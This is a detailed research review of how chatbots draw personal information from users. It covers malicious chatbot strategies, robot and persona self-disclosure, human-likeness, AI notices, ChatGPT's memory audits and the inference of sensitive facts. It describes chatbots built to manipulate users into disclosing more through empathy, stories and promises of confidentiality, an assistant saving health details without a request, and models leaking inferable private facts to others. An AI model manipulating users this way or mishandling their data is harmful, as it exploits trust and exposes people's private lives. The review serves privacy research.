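A King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), reported a much larger number. It stated that malicious chatbots could lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but it gave no calculation and did not name the groups being compared. The number appears in neither Zhan and colleagues' paper nor their conference slides. It does not come from the form comparison either, because 97.5% is about four times 24%.

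The number may be the ratio of what one of the most successful chatbots obtained to what one of the benign ones did. If so, it depends heavily on the very small amount the benign chatbot obtained. A chatbot that obtains an average of ten items gets ten times as much as one that obtains one, but 20 times as much as one that obtains half an item. The press release would have been more informative with both averages.

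### What the warmth contributed

The reciprocal chatbots obtained far more personal information than the benign ones, but the two strategies differed in how much they asked as well as in warmth. In about 85% of their conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked for personal information, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of warmth. The benefit-first strategy is a better comparison because the reciprocal strategy followed the same steps and added social ones. The reciprocal chatbots obtained fewer items of personal information than the benefit-first chatbots.

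One possible reason for this is that a sympathetic reply usually stays on the subject the user raised, so the next answer may add detail to one worry rather than open a new category. A count of items would miss much of that detail. The direct and benefit-first totals also include more false answers, which carry little risk for the user. Warmth may also have made people slightly less likely to list facts about themselves. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not score how private each disclosure was.

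The trial also can't show which of the social steps made people feel safe, because the reciprocal strategy combined empathy, stories, validation and promises of confidentiality. Any one of these might account for most of the effect. Participants' comments give a hint, since a minority found the stories about other people's experiences artificial but none complained about the supportive tone. The most troubling possibility is that the promises of confidentiality reassured people. In that case, they disclosed more because of a factual claim about who would see what they said, which bears on whether they consented.

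The participants were unusual too. Each had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more, so the researchers had selected people who reliably do what a task asks. Such people may treat a chatbot's questions as part of the job, which probably inflated disclosure to all the chatbots that asked. This makes the rates above 90% less reliable than the comparisons between strategies. It would also widen the gap between those chatbots and the form, which told people they could skip it.

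On the other hand, many participants lied about details that Prolific already had, which suggests that they were wary of the chatbot and not just cooperating with a study. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each person had only one conversation. Newer models are more fluent and might obtain more information, since the larger Llama model obtained more than the smaller one. But providers may also have made newer models harder to misuse in this way.

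### A robot that shared too much

An August 2026 experiment, *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues), found the reverse of what reciprocity predicts. Fifty people sorted plastic pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm, which also sorted pipes and made small talk through GPT-4o. The robot said little about itself to half of the participants. To the other half, it often mentioned invented experiences, mostly conversations it claimed to have had with other people. It disclosed something in about 46% of its remarks to the second group, compared with 17% to the first.

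Participants disclosed less to the robot that disclosed more. The researchers scored each participant remark as no, low or high disclosure. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the odds of a higher score were about 37% lower with the more disclosing robot (coefficient −0.46). Participants also felt they had disclosed less to it and rated it lower as a teammate.

Whether the robot had prompted the remark made a much bigger difference. Prompting had a coefficient of 1.60, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about five. The model also includes an interaction of 0.45 between prompting and the more disclosing robot. If the baseline is unprompted remarks, as is usual, that robot's effect on prompted remarks is −0.46 + 0.45, or almost zero. That would mean people answered both robots about equally openly, and the more disclosing robot's stories mainly reduced what they volunteered.

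Pineda and colleagues suggest three reasons. Personal stories may seem out of place coming from a machine built for lifting pipes. Participants may have found the stories inauthentic, and some did not recognise them as self-disclosure. One recalled that the robot had mentioned its degrees of freedom (the number of ways it can move) but little else about itself. The stories may also have made people worry about their privacy. One participant stopped talking because they thought the robot was "just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on".

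The last reason is the most useful for comparison with the chatbot trial, where the reciprocal chatbots also told stories about other people but promised confidentiality. A story about someone else's troubles can show that a subject is safe to discuss or that the speaker gossips. The interviews support this reading, but the experiment did not test it separately.

### A persona to match the user

Oh and colleagues tried to make a chatbot's disclosures more relevant. In their study, published in June 2026, a GPT-4o chatbot first asked people about a career worry. For one group, the system wrote five fictional characters who had faced a similar problem, and the user chose one to talk to. A second group talked to a chatbot that made brief, generic remarks about its own feelings or preferences, and a third to a chatbot that said nothing about itself. The researchers recruited 210 people and analysed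 data from 170, after excluding those who failed an attention check or went off topic.

The matched character improved rapport. Users' sense of a bond with it averaged 4.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the generic chatbot and 2.89 for the plain one. The researchers acknowledge that part of this difference may come from the pleasure of choosing a character.

The paper also reports more reciprocity in this group. GPT-4o scored the depth of disclosure in each message from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 2 or more as deep. After a deep disclosure by the matched character, users' next message was deep 62.0% of the time, compared with 24.9% after its other messages. With the generic chatbot, the rates were similar, at 42.5% after deep disclosures and 45.4% after other messages.

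That looks like strong evidence that a relevant story draws out a personal one. The averages for whole conversations give a different picture:

| Chatbot | User's depth in the opening interview | User's depth in the main conversation | Chatbot's depth in the main conversation | Chatbot's empathy in the main conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-disclosure | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Generic self-disclosure | 1.59 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.49 |
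| Matched character | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Users disclosed least, on average, to the matched character. The two results are compatible because the character seldom said anything deep. With an average depth of 0.44, at most 22% of its messages can have scored 2 or more. Even at that maximum, a rough estimate of the share of deep replies from users is

$$0.62 \times 0.22 + 0.249 \times 0.78 \approx 0.33,$$

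which is still below the 37.7% that the plain chatbot received. The deep exchanges may also have clustered at points where the conversation had already become personal, in which case the character's story was not necessarily what prompted the user's.

The matched character seems to have made people feel closer to the chatbot without making them tell it more. The results don't show that it made them more guarded, either. This group had already disclosed slightly less in the opening interview, before any character existed, and its average then fell by 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the plain chatbot. The paper does not test these differences for significance.

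### What would reconcile the results

In the study by Oh and colleagues, all three groups disclosed the most during the opening interview, when the chatbot revealed almost nothing about itself but asked questions and responded with empathy. Comparing this interview with the later conversation is not a fair test, because people naturally explain a problem at the start. But the result is consistent with the robot experiment, in which prompting mattered more than the robot's stories, and with the chatbot trial, in which every strategy that involved asking obtained far more information than the one that didn't.

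One possible explanation for all three studies is that questions largely determine how many facts people reveal, while sympathetic listening makes them more comfortable and honest, and perhaps more willing to go into detail. Under this explanation, a machine's stories about itself or other people help only when users find them relevant and believable and don't conclude that the machine repeats what it hears. The generic chatbot's results fit reasonably well, since it had the highest empathy score and the deepest disclosures in the main conversation. But chatbots also show more empathy when users confide more, so the empathy may have been a cause or a result of the deeper disclosures.

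Researchers could test this explanation by turning four features of a chatbot on and off independently, which would make 16 versions: questions, empathy, stories and promises of confidentiality. Even 502 participants would give two groups of 251 for every comparison, because each feature would be present for half of them. The researchers would need to know some private facts about the participants in advance, and to score disclosures for sensitivity and truth as well as number. If the explanation is right, removing the questions would cause the largest drop in the number of facts disclosed, while removing the empathy would mainly increase the number of lies.

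## Whether seeming human makes people tell more

An assistant can ask useful questions and respond kindly without seeming much like a person, but providers often give it a name, a natural voice or a chatty style. Researchers disagree about how these features affect disclosure. The *social-habit* explanation is that people respond to a machine with human features much as they would to a person, so they confide in it more. The *absence-of-judgement* explanation is that people confide in a machine because nobody is there to think less of them, so making it seem human could make them more guarded. Experiments support parts of both. Users often give a simpler reason, that an assistant helps more when it has more information about them.

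### What each explanation predicts

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people treat computers and television like real people and places. Researchers call this theory "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon described experiments in which people followed social norms of politeness and reciprocity with computers. Nass and Moon explained this behavior as automatic habit, not *anthropomorphism* (attributing human feelings or intentions to a machine).

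The secretary's request fits this theory, because she treated an exchange with a program as a private conversation. But the only person she sent away was Weizenbaum, which fits the absence-of-judgement explanation equally well. The two explanations differ more clearly in what they predict:

| Change | Social habits | Absence of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets a human name, face or manner | People disclose more | People disclose less, if it starts to feel like someone who could judge them |
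| A notice reminds users that it is a machine | Little change if the habits are automatic; less disclosure if they depend on forgetting | People disclose more, unless they already had this in mind |

People may tell a machine more partly because its manner is friendly and partly because they are certain that nobody is listening. Testing these two explanations therefore means separating how human the machine seems from whether people think a person is there.

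### An interviewer that people believed was automated

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, nodded and made remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer program controlled her, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what she said. Separately, they varied whether software or a hidden operator actually controlled her.

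People who believed a computer was running the interviewer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was (an average score of 16.5, compared with 18.6). They also did less to present themselves favourably (56.3, compared with 59.8). Who actually ran the interviewer made no significant difference to either score.

The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers analysed only 154 people, partly because they dropped anyone who misremembered or disbelieved what they were told about who controlled the interviewer. Excluding people for what they believed afterwards can leave two groups that differ in other ways too.

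Both scores come from questionnaires, so they measure how comfortable people felt rather than how much they revealed. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) adds some evidence about behavior. Video analysis found more intense signs of sadness on the faces of people who thought the interviewer was automated. One participant who thought others were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

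This is good evidence that people hold back when they think somebody is listening. It doesn't show that a face or a warm manner makes them hold back, because the interviewer had both in every session. Gratch and colleagues hoped to combine the rapport of a human-like manner with the safety of a machine.

They also describe a survey method that helps explain why stored transcripts may not deter people. Respondents write down their answers and seal them in an envelope, so the interviewer never sees them. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually read what they wrote. A chat window is similar, because the provider may keep a message and have someone review it, but nobody reacts with shock when the user sends it.

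### Making a machine more human

Research on interviews suggests that a face can make people more careful. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* describes another experiment in which people gave more socially approved answers to a human-like interface than to plain text, though other researchers found little support for this in surveys.

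*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), however, cites several studies in which human-like features increased trust and disclosure, even among people who otherwise guard their privacy. Cox acknowledges that the findings conflict.

The largest recent experiment measured trust, through which human-likeness might increase disclosure. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name and icon, used emojis and varied their response speed. Some had instructions to be warm, show empathy and ask social follow-up questions. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to a language model.

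People rated the version with both sets of features as more human-like than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. This effect was less consistent than the abstract implies, since it was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. The conversations avoided sensitive subjects, so participants had little reason to hold anything back.

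In an earlier part of the same research, 1,100 people described what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), how well it understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Users seem to judge how human a chatbot is partly by how well it converses, so it is hard to change how human an assistant seems without also changing how useful it is.

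In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about disclosure and found that they were no more willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor. The study had 373 people imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The script was the same for everyone, but some imagined a doctor in the room, some saw a chat with a doctor and some saw a chat with a bot. Participants felt about equally uninhibited in all three cases. They were most willing to disclose to the doctor in the room (an average score of 4.78), followed by the doctor in the chat (4.23) and the chatbot (3.85).

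According to the abstract, people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was not statistically significant. Many participants in the doctor group may not have believed the doctor was human, since they rated their agreement that they had chatted with a machine at 5.12 out of 7 on average. More fundamentally, participants only imagined giving their answers, so they had much less reason to fear being judged, which is the fear a machine might relieve.

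*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a familiar companion with one that presented itself as a stranger in each conversation. When the first conversation was about feelings, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger, which fits the "stranger on the train" comparison. When it was about facts, this difference disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more.

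These recent experiments measured trust, comfort and stated willingness to disclose, which may differ from what people reveal. They give no good reason to expect that a human name or face will, in general, make people reveal more sensitive information.

### Confiding in AI because it is not human

Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, examined whether people confide more in an AI if they value its not being human. The data came from an online survey of 2,400 users of generative AI in Japan, aged 18 to 69, in 2025. Shibuya grouped them by two perceptions:

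- **Non-humanity.** The person chose, as a reason for using AI, that they needn't worry what it thinks because it is not human.
- **Structural similarity.** The person agreed that the AI's logic or way of thinking resembled their own.

The main outcome was whether people had consulted an AI about something they could not tell others.

| Group | People | Had confided | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
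| Neither perception (baseline) | 1,986 | 8.9% | 1 |
| Similarity only | 262 | 16.8% | 2.08 |
| Non-humanity only | 91 | 40.7% | 7.05 |
| Both perceptions | 61 | 52.5% | 11.35 |

The *odds* of confiding are the number of people who confided divided by the number who did not. An *odds ratio* divides one group's odds by another's. Among people with both perceptions, 32 had confided and 29 had not. In the baseline group, 176 had and 1,810 had not. The odds ratio is therefore

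$$\frac{32/29}{176/1810} \approx 11.35.$$

Shibuya mistakenly calls this an eleven-fold increase in likelihood. The share who had confided was about six times as high (52.5% compared with 8.9%). The eleven-fold figure is an odds ratio, and odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common in one of the groups. The estimate is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 6.71 to 19.20) because only 61 people had both perceptions.

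The paper also suggests that the two perceptions reinforce each other, but its numbers don't support this. The odds ratio for people with both perceptions is lower than the figure of about 14.7 (7.05 × 2.08) expected if neither perception strengthened the other's effect.

Shibuya acknowledges that a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. People may confide because an AI seems to think like them, or they may come to see it that way after confiding. The survey's wording adds to the problem because two of the answers overlap. When people say they use AI because they needn't worry what it thinks, they are close to saying that they tell it things they hide from others. Of the 289 people who had confided, 176 (61%) reported neither perception. The analysis did not measure how human the AI seemed, so it can't show whether people would have told a more human-like AI more or less.

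Shibuya suggests that designers could emphasise an AI's non-human nature to encourage deep disclosure, with safeguards for users. A provider that wanted more personal information could do the same without the safeguards, so a plainly mechanical assistant isn't necessarily safer for privacy.

### Empathy that users know is artificial

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Duke University, asked people directly for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. They interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States, who described empathy as having five components:

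- **Understanding:** grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions.
- **Resonating:** feeling emotions that match theirs.
- **Caring:** feeling genuine concern for them.
- **Expressing:** showing support through words or tone.
- **Helping:** giving practical advice, or challenging their opinions when appropriate.

Almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, although most thought AI could not share their feelings or care about them. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma. They said feeling understood made them more open, and they also gave extra personal details to get better help. One woman who had talked to a chatbot about her father's death felt understood when it recalled what she had said before.

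Knowing that the empathy was artificial affected people in opposite ways. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. The woman who had lost her father said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot seemed too robotic. If users differ this much, an experiment could find that human-likeness has no average effect even though it changes what many individuals disclose.

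The helpfulness that participants described could prompt disclosure even if neither of the two explanations applied. Someone may tell an assistant about his drinking to get better advice about sleep, without treating the assistant as a friend or thinking much about whether it can judge him. Empathy without help could even reduce disclosure. A few participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and responded to their frustration instead of fixing the problem, and one said this made her less open.

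Empathy can also give people a mistaken sense of security. A few participants assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their information better. The interviews can't show how common these reactions are, because the researchers chose only people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot. All 21 had also used one for therapy or companionship.

### What an AI notice can be expected to do

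A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" can only inform people who don't already know, and almost all participants in the persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) knew without one. Among those who saw no AI label, 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

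A notice that the speaker is an AI matters more where people could mistake it for a human, such as on a phone call. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) warns that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information inappropriately, and argues that AI systems should identify themselves when asked. Finding out could make these people more careful. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, an AI partner created more closeness than a human one only when the researchers labelled it as human. But the virtual interviewer experiment suggests that finding out that no human is listening may also make people feel freer to talk.

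Reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot, when they already know it, could lead them to disclose more by reminding them that no one is judging them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue this in an opinion paper, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They add that confiding tends to strengthen attachment, and that a reminder may distress someone who already feels alone. They are partly concerned about laws that require regular reminders. Most of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed felt deeply attached to a companion they knew was artificial, which supports one part of the argument.

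None of these studies randomly showed or withheld an AI notice and then measured what people disclosed. The best guess from the indirect evidence is that a notice has little effect on what most users tell an ordinary chatbot, though it could lead people to disclose either more or less about embarrassing subjects.

A notice that the user is talking to an AI also leaves out who else may see the conversation. In *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings*, some patients misjudged whether staff were supervising a chatbot that had introduced itself as a "virtual assistant". The man who told an assistant about his nightly bottle of wine already knew he was talking to a machine, and a reminder might only reassure him that nobody would be shocked. Telling him that the provider keeps the transcript and its staff may read it would give him a reason to reconsider.

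## Repeated conversations, stored memory and inferred facts

Suppose the man who cannot sleep had refused to say how much he drinks. He might disclose more if the assistant asked again a few messages later, or if he came back every evening for a week and got used to talking about himself. If he eventually mentioned the wine, the provider's software could save a note about it and give that note to the assistant in later chats. Even if he never mentioned alcohol, a model could guess from his other remarks that he drinks heavily.

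### Asking again after a refusal

The disclosure experiments described so far varied what chatbots ask and how warmly they respond, but did not test what happens when a chatbot keeps asking after someone declines to answer. The direct chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial asked for personal information in every exchange, so some participants probably faced repeated requests. But the trial compared whole strategies, so it can't isolate the effect of repeating a question that someone has declined to answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to ask questions using a simulated user that never refuses.

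Asking again after a refusal might lead some people to give in to stop the questions, and others to leave or make something up, as many users of the direct chatbots did. A good test would randomly assign people who decline a question to a chatbot that drops the subject or one that rephrases the question and asks again. The researchers would need to know the true answers in advance.

An assistant that keeps no record of a user's refusal to answer a question may accidentally ask it again in a new chat. An assistant that does keep a record could use it to avoid the subject, or to raise it again when the user seems more relaxed.

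### Five days of conversations

The evidence on repeated daily conversations is better. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, analysed 4,960 conversations with 992 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model introduced a set topic each day, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection.

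All participants first completed a long survey about their personality, habits and life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three arms. In the memory arm, the chatbot received a summary of the person's previous sessions. In the survey arm, it received a summary of their survey answers. In the control arm, it received neither and started afresh every day.

| Measure | Change during the study | Extra effect of memory |
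|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 per session | None detected |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation, as users rated it | +0.11 per session | None detected |
| Acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI | +0.74 from start to end | None detected |
| Disclosures counted in users' messages | +0.16 per session | A further +0.10 per session |

In the first column, people in all three arms felt closer to the chatbot, disclosed more and became more accepting of intimate disclosure to AI. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomised memory rather than repetition, so no group had only one conversation, or five conversations with something other than a chatbot. The topics also changed from day to day, and some may have called for more personal answers than others. About 10% of the people who finished the first session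 dropped out before the end, and they may have been the ones who liked it least.

The last row is the only sign that memory increased disclosure. Counted disclosures averaged 3.34 in the memory arm and 3.04 in the control arm (p = 0.052 after adjustment for comparing three arms). Disclosure grew faster with memory (p = 0.011), but the analysis was exploratory, so the researchers did not correct for the many other outcomes they examined.

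The timing does make the result more believable. The averages are estimates for the third session, so a gap of 0.30 that widens by 0.096 each session would be about

$$0.30 - 2 \times 0.096 \approx 0.11$$

on the first day and 0.49 on the fifth. A small gap on the first day is what one would expect, since the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Memory might then raise disclosure simply because the chatbot can ask how yesterday's difficult phone call went. The effect is small, however, and another trial would have to find it again before anyone could rely on it.

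People in the memory arm did not rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate. If the effect is real, they may not have noticed it, or they may have mentioned more facts without saying anything more private, which in Altman and Taylor's terms is breadth without depth.

The paper is inconsistent about regret. In the main text, Akbulut and colleagues report that neither personalised arm differed from the control arm in regret about sharing information or about decisions during the study. In a figure caption, however, they write that personalising from the survey "may increase information-sharing regret". The main text is the better guide, because the estimated difference was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.09, which is not statistically significant even before any correction. They also write in the caption that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy, but report no significant difference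 in the main text.

Participants also had little to regret, because they answered right after the last session, before anything had happened to their information. Someone whose employer or insurer later saw the transcript might regret what they had shared.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The researchers controlled the summary that the trial's chatbot received, whereas commercial assistants automatically select what to keep. Under ChatGPT's original "saved memories" system, the model could write a short note during a conversation, such as "User is learning Python", which would then be available in later chats. Two research groups audited these notes in 2026 using chat histories that users had donated.

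| | February 2026 audit | September 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Users with saved notes | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Location | Mostly the United States and Europe | India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
| Notes examined | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Model that labelled the notes | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Saved without an explicit request | 96% | 95% |

The first audit, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used a subset of the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. The second, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, focused on health information.

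To identify which notes users had asked for, both groups searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "note that". The September group also allowed for misspellings and covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. This method can miss requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of unrequested notes may be somewhat lower, but it is unlikely to be much lower. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes, apparently from the same donors as the September audit, and found signs of a request in only 0.6%.

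In the February audit, 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained special-category data, most often about health. The researchers report that 54% of participants had special-category data stored. This probably means 54% of the 65 people with notes, or about 35 people. The same analysis reports that 91% had personal data stored, and 91% of all 80 participants would be about 73 people, more than the number who had notes.

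The figure for participants is less certain than the figure for notes. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones only 74% of the time on average, and a single wrong label is enough to add someone to the 54%. The 65 participants averaged about 32 notes each. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 2% of harmless notes as special-category data, a person with 32 harmless notes would have a 48% chance of at least one wrong label.

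**Health.** In the September audit, the model marked 41% of notes as containing health information but gave 82% of notes a risk score of 1, which the researchers define as no personal health data, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The most common health category was "socio-demographic proxies", details such as age or occupation given as context for a medical question. The model may well have applied this category to notes that merely mentioned a job. Without this category, the share of notes with health information falls to about 16%, which is roughly consistent with the risk scores.

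The September audit's numbers don't support its further conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health details. The same share of notes and conversations, 3.6%, received high or extreme risk scores, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of health disclosures in the notes than in the conversations. Memory does change how long a detail lasts and how easy it is to find. A remark about treatment for opioid addiction would be easier to spot in a list of 30 notes than in a chat history of thousands of lines.

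Garimella judged that about 65% of the notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The others included a full list of one person's psychiatric drugs with doses, and a database password. More than a quarter of the users had notes that identified somebody else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague, who had no way of knowing this. This was a quick first analysis, and Garimella warns that its results need manual checking.

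### What OpenAI told users about memory

The September audit overstates the conflict between the unrequested notes and OpenAI's promise that users control what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's FAQ, as the February group recorded it on 23 January 2026, told users that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". Other OpenAI pages were more misleading. In June 2026, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still described saved memories as details that "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *Dreaming*, the announcement of a new memory system, likewise described the old one as relying on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something. The audits found that only about one note in twenty resulted from such an instruction.

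The conflict over sensitive information is more serious. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that when OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* contains the same commitment, and OpenAI told users in the January 2026 questions and answers that it had trained ChatGPT accordingly.

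The February audit shows that this training did not fully work. About 144 of the 2,050 notes contained special-category data, but users had explicitly requested only 84 notes of any kind. Even if all 84 contained special-category data, ChatGPT saved about 60 such notes without an explicit request. Labelling errors could lower that number, but they would bring it to zero only if they overwhelmingly overcounted special-category notes or undercounted requests.

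By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* said that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and it no longer included the sentence about training. The new wording describes what the auditors found more accurately but gives users less assurance. In September, the older assurance was still on another OpenAI help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

OpenAI began introducing a new version of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", now combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. If someone mentions a trip to Singapore in July, the memory can later change to record that the trip has happened. An earlier version of this process had run alongside saved memories since April 2025. Both audits counted only saved memories,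 so they missed any information ChatGPT held through this process.

Outsiders may find the new system harder to check. Users see a summary, which OpenAI acknowledges can leave out details that ChatGPT uses. The September group also found that the files users export no longer appear to contain memory entries. Users can correct the summary or turn memory off, but researchers can't repeat these audits in the same way.

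### How earlier disclosures change later replies

What a user said earlier in a conversation can influence an assistant even without stored notes, because the model receives the previous messages along with each new one. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE), a way to measure this influence.

TraDE uses four levels of disclosure, from public facts (level 1) to emotional vulnerability (level 4). A language model plays a person with a particular worry and talks to the model under test, following a fixed sequence of levels. One conversation might rise gradually from level 1 to level 4, while another stays at level 4 throughout. The researchers then add the same new message to both conversations and compare the replies. Three language models, all of which were also tested, score each reply on 26 behaviors, such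 as showing empathy or accepting the user's view of a situation.

Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier disclosures made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%). They most often affected whether the model accepted the user's account or challenged it. In one pair of conversations with Qwen3-32B, the simulated user wrote about focusing on work and climbing. The reply described this as a smart way to manage energy when the user had opened up gradually, but as a "shield" against deeper feelings when the user had been vulnerable throughout.

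These effects weakened but often persisted. Kwok and colleagues rechecked 38 differences that had appeared after a run of deep disclosures, this time after four shallow messages. They could still detect 30 of them, at a median of 58% of the original size. In one of these conversations, the user had mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and coursework. When the user later needed to find a marking guide, GPT-5.6 Sol offered advice in case searching for it "starts another panic attack".

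Kwok and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to accumulated exposure to deep disclosure, but the evidence for this is mixed. Changing the depth and duration of disclosure together produced significant differences in 85 of 416 comparisons, while changing only the average depth, with the deepest point and its position held constant, did so in 10 of 1,248. They accept that they can't tell whether depth, duration or recency was responsible.

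TraDE measures only the model's later behavior, because its simulated users followed a script and could not open up further or withdraw. A real person might find the reminder about panic attacks caring and say more, or might regret mentioning them. An experiment could use TraDE's matched conversations with real users and count what they disclose afterwards.

### Facts that nobody stated

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) treats memory and inference as two steps. The first extracts a fact from what someone wrote, and the second draws a conclusion that goes beyond it. If a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, an assistant could remember the request. It could also infer something about her health, her job and how she gets on with her manager.

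ChatGPT's saved notes included both facts that users stated and facts that it inferred. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that 84% of notes were directly grounded in what users wrote, but that figure seems to be the average share of a note's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. Common words would inflate that share. In a more useful test, GPT-4o assessed whether each note followed from the history, and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased the user, 14% were reasonable inferences and 9% had weak support or none. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". Some of the poorly supported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

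This kind of inference predates chatbots. In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook likes could reveal private attributes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues reported that language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit posts with high accuracy, without special training for the task.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to arrange a work trip and mentions that she wants fully cooked food, no alcohol and an aisle seat. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest that she is pregnant. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as clues to pregnancy.

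Probability theory explains why the combination reveals so much more than its parts. Suppose 2% of the women who make such bookings are pregnant, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose too that pregnant women are 3 times as likely as the others to ask for no alcohol, 10 times as likely to insist on fully cooked food, and twice as likely to want an aisle seat. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the three requests are otherwise unrelated, the odds multiply:

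$$\frac{1}{49} \times 3 \times 10 \times 2 \approx 1.22$$

Odds of 1.22 to 1 equal a probability of about 55%. The food request alone would raise the probability only to 17%, the alcohol request to 6% and the seat request to 4%, so a user who considers each remark separately has no reason to withhold any of them. The conclusion could also be wrong, because a woman with a weakened immune system might make the same requests. The multiplication overstates the evidence when one such cause explains several of the clues.

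**Clues in an assistant's own messages.** Huang and colleagues tested whether assistants leak such clues when they write to other people. They gave five current models invented memories about a user, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes or financial trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, flights or meals, none of which required the sensitive fact. A separate language model read only the reply and made three guesses at the fact.

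The table shows the results when the assistants were instructed to protect privacy. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the fact. For inferred facts, the researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory contained no sensitive records.

| Model | Stated the fact | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
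| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

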